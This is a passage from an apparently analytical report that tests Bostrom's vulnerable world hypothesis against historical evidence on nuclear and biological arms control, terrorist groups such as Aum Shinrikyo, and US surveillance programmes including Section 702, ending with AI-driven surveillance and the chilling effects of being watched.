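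This made cheating much easier to recognize. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine is a danger signal, whatever its owner says the uranium is for. The consultants therefore expected to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. If the Authority suspected secret work in a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government to grant access. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs.

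The plan depended on uranium being indispensable and occurring in rich deposits only under special geological conditions. The consultants wrote that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay, iron or some other common material, as in the "easy nukes" scenario. Even with uranium, they aimed only for arrangements likely to remain valid for a decade or two, and they expected the line between safe and dangerous work to keep moving.

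### Why the Soviet Union refused

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the consultants' plan but, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, added mandatory inspection and the threat of sanctions. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which is available as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he named five offences that should bring swift and certain punishment:

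1. Illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb.
2. Illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one.
3. Seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed.
4. Wilfully interfering with the Authority's work.
5. Running a dangerous project without its licence, or in breach of it.

Baruch left the nations to negotiate the penalties, but insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He thought a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The controls had to be working before the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

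This was close to what Russell had asked for in the House of Lords the year before. In the commission's final vote, at the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members were in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the proposal's adoption. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from these years that radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

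The Soviet government wanted a ban on atomic weapons to come first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. He had a point, since the United States would have kept its bombs while other countries opened their mines to the Authority. Giving up the veto would also have taken away the Soviet Union's main protection in an organization where it was usually outvoted. According to OSTI's *International control*, the Americans saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe while their own army was rapidly demobilizing, and would not give up the bomb without adequate controls.

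Documents from Stalin's files suggest that better terms would not have changed the outcome. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Andrei Gromyko, who had led the Soviet side in the commission, was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and had understood that Truman would not give up his.

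According to the same files, Molotov suggested in November 1946 that the Soviet Union propose permanent international control, with special inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed, but wanted atomic energy inspection kept separate from inspection of general arms reductions, because only atomic inspection would be permanent. Neither side proposed an end date for it.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and Bostrom notes that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War. This buildup is strong evidence that states may fail to cooperate even when the danger is obvious and a detailed plan exists. But it gives less support to Bostrom's argument for starting early, because the American and Soviet governments each preferred having the bomb to trusting the other, and more years of negotiation would probably not have changed that.

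### Inspection with no end date

The system that states eventually accepted was much weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The treaty lets those five keep their weapons for the time being and requires all other members to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. Governments still own the mines, reactors and enrichment plants, an arrangement that the consultants of 1946 had thought hopeless.

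Safeguards work like a financial audit. Each government declares its nuclear material and facilities, keeps accounts and reports any changes. Inspectors check the accounts by counting, weighing and sampling the material, and use cameras and seals to reveal tampering between visits. If enough material for one bomb goes missing, they aim to notice before the government could turn it into a weapon, which for the most sensitive material means within about a month.

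In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, so the inspection system has no planned end. Under the standard agreement, inspectors can stop tracking a batch of material if it has been used up, is too diluted for any nuclear use or can no longer practically be recovered. But a country remains subject to inspection even after it gives up its weapons. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The IAEA checked South Africa's account of the programme and still sends inspectors there.

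Nuclear inspection is permanent but narrow. It covers well over a thousand facilities and other sites and costs roughly 150 million euros a year, thousands of times less than Bostrom's worldwide monitoring would at $140 per person. Because few people ever meet an inspector, permanent monitoring of uranium threatens ordinary freedom far less than temporary monitoring of everyone would.

The system has often failed to discover secret programmes by itself, as five well-known cases show.

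| Country | What the government hid | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A large weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly | Inspections after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War |
| North Korea | Some of its plutonium production | The IAEA's analysis of samples in 1992 |
| Iran | An enrichment plant under construction | An exiled opposition group in 2002 |
| Libya | Enrichment equipment bought from smugglers | Western intelligence and Libya's own admission in 2003 |
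| Syria | A building that the IAEA later judged very likely to be a reactor | Israeli intelligence, before Israel bombed it in 2007 |

North Korea was the only case in which routine safeguards first revealed the deception. Inspectors were good at checking what governments had declared but poor at finding undeclared activities. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places at short notice. Most countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

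Detection also does little good without enforcement. In 1993, North Korea refused the IAEA's request to inspect two more sites. In 2003 it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which members can do with only three months' notice, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

Iran shows how fragile the system remains in 2026. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them since. Nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

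Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but it also left inspectors unable to check what happened to the material.

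Even so, nuclear weapons have spread much less than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Inspection was not the only reason, since some countries relied on American protection and others found the bomb too expensive. But the count of exposed cheats leaves out governments that never tried because they expected to be caught. The record suggests that imperfect inspection can be very useful when the material is scarce and the world can survive a few failures.

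### A ban without inspectors

Biological weapons do not depend on a rare material like uranium that inspectors can count. Dangerous microbes occur in nature and multiply, and the same laboratories can serve medicine or war. This is one reason later proposals rely on other controls, such as screening orders for synthetic genes.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Governments agreed on it less than three years after the United States gave up its programme in 1969. They did so partly because military planners doubted the weapons were useful and partly because the treaty did not require members to open their laboratories to inspection. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where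 the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. From the early 1970s it expanded its weapons programme behind an ostensibly civilian organization called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement collapsed before outsiders had seen the main military laboratories.

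The Soviet biological weapons programme strongly supports Bostrom's premise that global governance is weak, but it also raises a problem for his proposal of preventive surveillance. The Soviet government watched its people more closely than most governments ever have. That surveillance, along with its control over travel, publishing and conversation, made it easier to prepare for mass killing in secret.

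It is hard to say whether inspectors would have caught the Soviet programme. United Nations inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than any arms treaty provides, yet they needed four years after the 1991 war to get the government to admit it had made biological weapons. Regular visits to Soviet institutes would at least have made concealment harder and given suspicious governments a place to start investigating.

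Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed adding an inspection system intermittently for three decades. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. In 2022 the members set up a working group to consider verification again, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The convention still has no inspectors, only a support office with a handful of staff. Its members are due to hold their next full review by the end of 2027.

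### Aum Shinrikyo

Few private groups have pursued mass killing as seriously as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) based *Aum Shinrikyo* on interviews and correspondence with the sect's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, describes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* how the sect's purpose changed. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers could prevent an apocalypse, and later that it was inevitable and only they would survive. Finally he decided that they should hasten it, apparently after the sect spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and received almost no votes.

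Asahara is thus a real example of someone who wanted to end the world, though he does not fit Bostrom's apocalyptic residual exactly, because he expected the sect to survive. His motives were also mixed, since he seems to have ordered the subway attack at least partly to disrupt a police raid.

By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. It had bought a military helicopter and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Two nerve gas attacks by the sect killed 20 people and sickened thousands, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). But its biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone, although members released large amounts of material in and around Tokyo several times between 1990 and 1993. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick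 to make groups like his waste their time.

Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reproduces the main conclusions of a study by Danzig and colleagues, several of them about the sect's organization. The leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves, which protected the secret but deprived them of other people's skills. The hierarchy supplied money quickly but gave control to people with poor judgement. Accidents did not stop the work, and the leaders persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected. Danzig and colleagues warn against taking comfort from a group's failures, because Aum kept trying and eventually succeeded with chemical weapons.

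The police had several chances to stop the sect. In 1990 they arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The sect wrongly took this to mean a raid was imminent and dismantled its weapons facilities. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The police later had evidence that the sect was making chemical weapons, but no Japanese law specifically banned the manufacture of poison gas.

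A better law and a prompt laboratory test might therefore have prevented the attack without any new surveillance. This is evidence against Bostrom's premise that narrower measures are not enough, at least for a large group that takes years to build a weapon. It is weaker evidence about someone who could build one alone in an afternoon. The clues are also much easier to interpret in hindsight, and Danzig and colleagues think that even correct information about parts of the programme would probably have misled investigators at the time.

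### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

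If the FBI was right, one insider succeeded where a sect with thousands of members and millions of dollars had failed. Ivins had the training, the equipment and legal access to the material, and he had advised the investigators. This supports watching the few people with access to dangerous materials instead of everyone. But it also shows that people approved by an institution can't always be trusted, and this would apply to the staff of a surveillance system too. The government responded to the letters partly by spending more on biodefence research, which gave more people access to dangerous pathogens.

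### How much the record can tell survivors

The cases prove that the motive exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. About a dozen people in Aum's inner circle carried out its crimes. In a country of about 125 million, that is roughly one person in 10 million, a tenth of the rate that Bostrom guesses for the apocalyptic residual. Japan is unrepresentative, since it is included here only because it had such a group. But the count of known cases is also incomplete. The authorities did not notice Aum's biological attacks when they happened, and if the sect had given up in 1993, the attacks might never have become known.

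Bleek writes that Aum and the anthrax letters are the only two known private efforts to make and spread biological weapons of this kind. After the subway attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. When *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those forecasts, about 25 years after Aum was active, nothing on that scale had happened. Those who wanted mass death lacked materials, skill or good judgement, and often all three, but this is reassuring only while the weapons remain difficult to make.

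A more basic difficulty is that any civilization that looks back on its past will find that it survived, however dangerous that past was. It is therefore hard to tell from survival alone whether humanity was lucky, as Bostrom holds, or was never in much danger.

The problem is smaller for disasters at Bostrom's threshold, because 85 per cent of people could survive one and observe that it had happened. The absence of such a disaster is therefore evidence about the risk, though not very precise evidence. Suppose an observer in 1945 thought it equally likely that the annual chance of a nuclear war on that scale was 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. After 81 years without one, the observer should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50 to about 32 per cent. If the higher figure were 5 per cent, its probability would fall below 2 per cent. The record is thus strong evidence against an annual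 risk as high as 5 per cent, but it doesn't rule out 1 per cent, a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's survival is evidence about the risk of extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, people who are alive after decades with nuclear weapons have some reason to think the danger was modest. Others reply that survival is no evidence either way, because observers could only find themselves in a world that survived.

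Near misses can help show how great the risk of nuclear war has been, because survivors can count them whether the risk was high or low. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Many such incidents would suggest that the absence of nuclear war owed a good deal to luck. But historians have to estimate how close each one came to war, and governments may still be keeping some of them secret.

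## Observed surveillance programmes: what they prevent and whether they are wound down

Governments already monitor large numbers of people to stop crimes and attacks. Their programmes are all far less extensive than Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, but they offer evidence on how much monitoring prevents and what happens when somebody tries to end it.

### What monitoring has prevented

After the September 2001 attacks, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies. The records listed the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, but not what people said. For more than four years the NSA relied on the president's authority alone. From May 2006 it had the approval of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret and renewed the order about every 90 days. The public learned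 of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it to the *Guardian*.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, then reviewed the programme. Its members read classified documents, questioned the intelligence agencies and watched the NSA demonstrate the system. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the chairman's testimony to Congress, describes how the programme worked. Before a search, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable grounds to suspect that a phone number was linked to terrorism. Analysts could then retrieve the records of that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and their contacts in turn. If each number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would cover about 427,000 numbers.

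The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a "concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations* quotes the board as adding that it knew of no instance in which the records had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect. James Ball, who worked on the Snowden documents for the *Guardian*, similarly writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the one success the NSA could show Congress was catching a donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab.

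President Obama defended the NSA's surveillance by saying that it had averted at least 50 threats. The think tank New America tested such claims in January 2014 by examining the cases of 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism since 2001, and who had links to al-Qaeda or shared its ideology. It tried to establish what had started each investigation. Most began with informants, tips from local communities or targeted intelligence work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says*. New America found that the NSA's bulk phone records had helped to start at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, or about four.

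In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, Cahall, Bergen and Schneider argue that officials had more trouble using the information they already had than collecting more. For example, officials knew before the September 2001 attacks that two of the hijackers were in the United States.

A critic on the national security site Lawfare called the New America report "fatally flawed". The report draws on court files, which may leave out secret sources, and its sample of people charged in the United States misses plots that intelligence agencies helped to break up abroad. These weaknesses matter less for its conclusion about the phone records, because the oversight board had access to classified files and reached much the same conclusion.

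The evidence for targeted collection is better. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA and other agencies obtain from American companies the emails, calls and messages of selected foreigners abroad, without a court order for each person. In a second report in July 2014, the oversight board counted about 30 cases in which Section 702 surveillance had first alerted the authorities to a terrorist or plot. The best known is a plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when a man in Colorado wrote to that address for help with explosives.

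ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that officials credit Section 702 with insight into ransomware attacks and with contributing to the killing of al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in 2022. The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). That figure measures how much officials use the information, but does not show how many attacks would have succeeded without it or whether a slower method would have produced the same reports.

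Researchers have studied street cameras much more rigorously. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues, 2019) pooled 76 evaluations from a 40-year period, each comparing the change in crime in an area that got cameras with the change in a similar area without them. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in the areas with cameras relative to the others, and by 37 per cent in car parks. Cameras reduced crime more when somebody was watching the screens and when they were combined with other measures such as better lighting. They had no significant effect on violent crime.

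Even 13 per cent may be slightly too high, because councils tend to install cameras after a year of high crime, and crime often falls after such a year anyway. A comparison area corrects for this only if its crime was unusually high in the same year. Cameras also work better against some crimes than others, in a way that is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop mass killers by watching them. A visible camera can deter a car thief, who can choose another car or go home, but it has little effect on people who are drunk, enraged or willing to die.

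None of these programmes attempted the level of surveillance that the vulnerable world hypothesis calls for. If a single successful attack could devastate civilization, the system might be able to miss only about one attacker in a million, and no police force or intelligence agency has ever worked to that standard. The phone programme also lacked the audio and video that Bostrom's system would collect. Its failure is therefore strong evidence against the claims officials made for it, but weak evidence about what total monitoring could do. Because plots were rare, even a programme that worked well would have had few successes to report.

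The reviews also suggest that targeted collection does well because suspects contact people the agencies are already watching. The agencies found the man in Colorado because he wrote to one such person. This advantage may not carry over to a Type-1 threat, since a lone attacker who learned a recipe from a published paper might never contact anyone suspicious.

### Monitoring and political control

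Bostrom fears that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues tested whether it does so in China. They collected news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition software. Local police bought more of this software and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

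The economists tested whether the purchases worked by using the weather, which affects how much people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere. This evidence is indirect, and news reports may miss small protests, especially where censors are active. But it is among the best evidence that modern monitoring can suppress dissent as well as respond to it.

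*AI-tocracy* also found that firms with police contracts later developed more software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export it. A surveillance system can therefore weaken the protests that might end it and create an industry that profits from its continued use.

East Germany shows how long the damage can last. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff in 1989 and nearly twice as many informers, in a country of 16 million people. Each district had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited far more informers than others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders, where people had lived under the same laws and planned economy but with different numbers of informers.

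After reunification, people in counties that the Stasi had infiltrated more heavily trusted strangers and public institutions less. They also earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves. The comparison would be misleading if districts also differed in other ways that mattered later, or if trusting and enterprising people moved away from the most heavily infiltrated places. These differences were still measurable many years after the Stasi was dissolved. Abolishing a surveillance system, even one that lasted only four decades, does not immediately restore the trust that people would need to discuss their values openly.

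Democracies have misused monitoring too, though on a much smaller scale. Surveillance under Section 702 targets foreigners but also captures their conversations with Americans. The FBI can search the stored material for an American's name without a warrant. ABC News reports that analysts improperly searched it for information related to the 2020 racial justice protests, the January 2021 Capitol riot, and state and federal politicians.

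Congress and the FBI then tightened the rules. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, shows how many searches about Americans the FBI made each year.

| Year | FBI searches about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

This fall of 94 per cent in three years is good evidence that rules can restrain officials who already have the data. The number then rose by a third in 2025, which the government's annual report called a slight increase. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the figures mean.

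Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains how the purposes of Section 702 have expanded. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to deal with terrorists, spies and foreign powers. In 2024 it added the international drug trade and widened the range of companies that must cooperate. This is function creep, but Congress voted for it openly, and many voters would approve of it because overdoses kill far more Americans than terrorists do. The 2024 law also permanently banned the agencies from collecting messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from one.

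The number of targets has also grown, from an estimated 129,080, apparently for 2017 (HSToday, *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*), to 349,823 by 2025 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

Misuse is sometimes unintentional. The oversight board found no bad faith among the officials who ran the telephone programme. It attributed their repeated breaches of the court's rules to the system's size and complexity, both of which would be far greater in a worldwide system.

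### Two programmes with expiry dates

Section 702 grew out of an emergency programme that President George W. Bush authorized after the attacks of September 2001. He did not go to the surveillance court because his administration considered its procedures too slow. After the press revealed the programme in 2005, the government sought legal authority for it. In August 2007 Congress passed a law that was to last 180 days. Section 702, which replaced that law in July 2008, also had an expiry date, and Congress has set a new one at each renewal.

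| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Renewed it for five years |
| End of 2017 | Extended it for a few weeks, then renewed it for six years |
| End of 2023 | Extended it to April 2024, then renewed it for two years with 56 changes |
| 20 April 2026 | Extended it briefly, in the end to 12 June |
| 12 June 2026 | Let it expire |

In the June 2026 vote, Democrats refused to extend the law while Bill Pulte was in line to oversee it. President Trump had chosen Pulte, a housing official with no known background in national security, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had used his housing post to promote mortgage fraud investigations of people Trump regarded as enemies. Some Republicans distrusted the intelligence agencies for reasons of their own. The vote had little to do with whether the country still needed the programme. The resulting lapse was the first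 since 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

Collection continued after the expiry. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March. Companies must still hand over data, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen had asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

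The current order runs until 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies would need an individual court order for most targets, with evidence that each was a foreign power or its agent. A court could hardly apply this much higher standard to 350,000 people a year.

Few people in Washington expect that to happen. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to act quickly because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, a longstanding critic, who sees strong bipartisan support for reform. He and other critics want the FBI to obtain a warrant before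 searching for Americans' messages. In mid-November negotiators had still not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill.

Even most critics of Section 702 want to keep it with changes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is a partial exception, since it argued in June that the law should lapse if Congress would not require warrants.

The NSA ended its bulk collection of telephone records in November 2015. A federal appeals court had ruled that May that the law did not authorize the programme, as the oversight board had already concluded. Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request those within two steps of an approved number.

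The narrower programme was still very large. The trade publication FCW reported that in 2018 the NSA received 434 million call records, including duplicates, by targeting 11 people. PCLOB found that these records covered more than 19 million phone numbers. The phone companies' data contained errors that the NSA could not permanently fix, so it kept receiving records it had no right to receive. Between 2015 and 2019, the programme produced 15 intelligence reports. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) states that only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI looked into one person without taking further action and opened one investigation.

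The programme had cost over $100 million, or more than $6 million for each report. The NSA suspended it in early 2019, saying that its value did not justify the costs and the legal problems. The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to renew the authority permanently. Congress did not, and the authority expired in March 2020.

Both programmes had expiry dates, so the dates alone cannot explain why only one was wound down. Four other differences probably mattered:

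- Reviewers with access to secret files concluded that the phone records were nearly useless. The same board judged Section 702 valuable.
- The phone programme covered almost every American. Section 702 officially targets foreigners abroad, who cannot vote in American elections.
- An appeals court found the phone programme unlawful, whereas the surveillance court has approved Section 702 year after year.
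- The NSA no longer wanted the phone records. People had moved to messaging apps, and the agency had other sources.

Two cases cannot show which of these was decisive, but the first and last suggest that a future system guarding against a real black ball would be hard to end. The phone programme ended because its own operators could see that it did very little. If a programme did prevent disasters, its operators would be satisfied, its reviews would be favourable, and each renewal would be easier to justify than the last.

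Expiry dates were still useful because they forced Congress to debate Section 702 every few years, and nearly all the limits on it came from those debates. They also gave legislators a way to object when they distrusted the person about to take charge. But if surveillance were protecting against a weapon that could kill billions, a legislature could not safely let it lapse over an appointment, so a threat to do so would be either reckless or not credible.

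### Public support after attacks

Public opinion might help end a surveillance system once fear has faded. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for decades whether the average person will have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism.

| Date of survey | Necessary to give up some liberties |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 29% |
| September 2001 | 55% |
| 2004 | 38% |
| 2011 | 40% |

Support thus nearly doubled after the attacks and lost about two-thirds of the gain within three years, but then stayed well above its old level. Support for particular powers fell faster. In September 2001, Harris, another polling firm, found that 54 per cent of Americans wanted more government monitoring of mobile phones and email. Six months later, 44 per cent did.

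Public opinion can also swing back towards security. In July 2013, a month after Snowden's disclosures, Pew found that 47 per cent of respondents were more concerned that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, and 35 per cent that they had not gone far enough to protect the country. In December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 28 per cent were more concerned that the policies had gone too far, and 56 per cent that they had not gone far enough.

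These surveys support Bostrom's expectation that the public would accept drastic measures after a catastrophe. They also suggest that acceptance fades long before the measures end. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks, while support was near its peak, and the telephone programme begun in the same period ran for 14 years. For much of that time most Americans did not know the programme existed, so their declining support could not affect it.

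However, the response to a single terrorist attack is a poor guide to how people would respond to permanent vulnerability. Fear faded after September 2001 partly because no attack of similar size followed. Support for surveillance might never fade if attackers destroyed a city every few years. If surveillance prevented every attack, people might forget why they had accepted it and demand an end to it while the danger remained. The surveys are also all American, so we can infer little from them about how people elsewhere would respond to a global system.

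### AI and the cost of watching

For most of the period these studies cover, governments could collect far more data than they could examine, and the shortage of analysts protected many people in practice. Ball recalls that the NSA wanted to "collect it all" but could not analyse so much data in real time. London has cameras everywhere, but he notes that hardly anyone watches the recordings.

Ball argues that AI has removed this protection. After speaking over several months to police, former intelligence officers and people inside large AI companies, he concluded that pervasive surveillance no longer depends on new inventions, only on policy and budgets. In a scenario he describes, federal agents identify protesters by linking anonymous social media accounts to commercial data, while AI-run accounts gain the trust of private chat groups. Each step uses existing technology. But the scenario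 is imaginary, and it concerns activists, who tend to announce their plans and so are easier to find than one secretive person with a dangerous recipe.

The cost of analysis may have fallen a long way. Suppose a person speaks 15,000 words a day and software can screen a million words for 15 cents, which is about what small language models cost to run in 2025. Screening everything that person says for a year would cost roughly 82 cents. A human listener would need several hours a day to do the same work. Bostrom's budget was $140 per person per year, so screening speech would now use less than 1% of it. Video costs much more to analyse, and cheap software would raise many false alarms that people or more expensive software would have to check.

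*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems that governments already use, including Flock's number-plate cameras in the United States, vans with live facial recognition in Britain, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which Chinese police have used in Xinjiang. It traces each system through ten stages, from the original idea through purchasing and testing to later oversight. The researchers found many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, although they had expected large differences. For example, in both, police used data that other agencies had collected for administration, and staff ignored the rules meant to keep a human in control.

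Sania and colleagues chose six well-documented and controversial systems, so their study cannot show how common these features are. One of the six, Slimme Check, was software that picked out welfare applications for investigation in Amsterdam. The city abandoned it in 2023 when a trial revealed biased results. This was easy to do because the pilot was small and officials could go back to checking applications by hand.

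The ease of analysing personal data with AI has led to an open dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. US agencies can legally buy Americans' location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could assemble such scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

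The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, but insisted on a contract that allowed every lawful use of Anthropic's products. It believed that elected officials and the law should set the limits, not a supplier. When Anthropic would not agree, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and, after public criticism, added wording that forbade intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

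The department's argument has some merit, since nobody elected Anthropic. But the law the department cited was written when buying a million people's records was of little use without thousands of analysts to read them. Civil liberties groups have asked Congress to require a court order for such purchases as part of any renewal of Section 702. Until Congress does so, contracts with AI companies are one of the few limits on what agencies may do with the data they buy. These contracts are a weak limit, because an agency can change suppliers or run an openly available model on its own computers, where no developer can refuse it.

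## Experiments and before-and-after studies: how people think and speak when watched

Even a surveillance system that nobody abused might change people because they knew about it. Bostrom suggests that people who believe everything they say and do is "on the record" might become "more guarded and blandly conventional", keeping to approved opinions for fear of an outraged mob or a permanent stain on their résumés. But he also thinks a society with less crime might become more trusting, which could help new kinds of cooperation grow. Researchers have tested the first prediction much more than the second.

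Surveillance could affect what people say in public, read in private and come to believe. There is a fair amount of evidence about speech, some about reading and almost none about belief.

Lawyers speak of a "chilling effect" when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they think someone is watching. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what people would otherwise have done. In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer called the theory's assumptions about behaviour "most likely unprovable" (quoted in Penney, *Chilling Effects*, 2016). In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance partly because it found the challengers' fears of being watched too speculative. Snowden's disclosures began four months later, and millions of people learned that the NSA was collecting data from internet companies. Because the date was known,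 researchers could compare behaviour before and after it.

### Reading and searching

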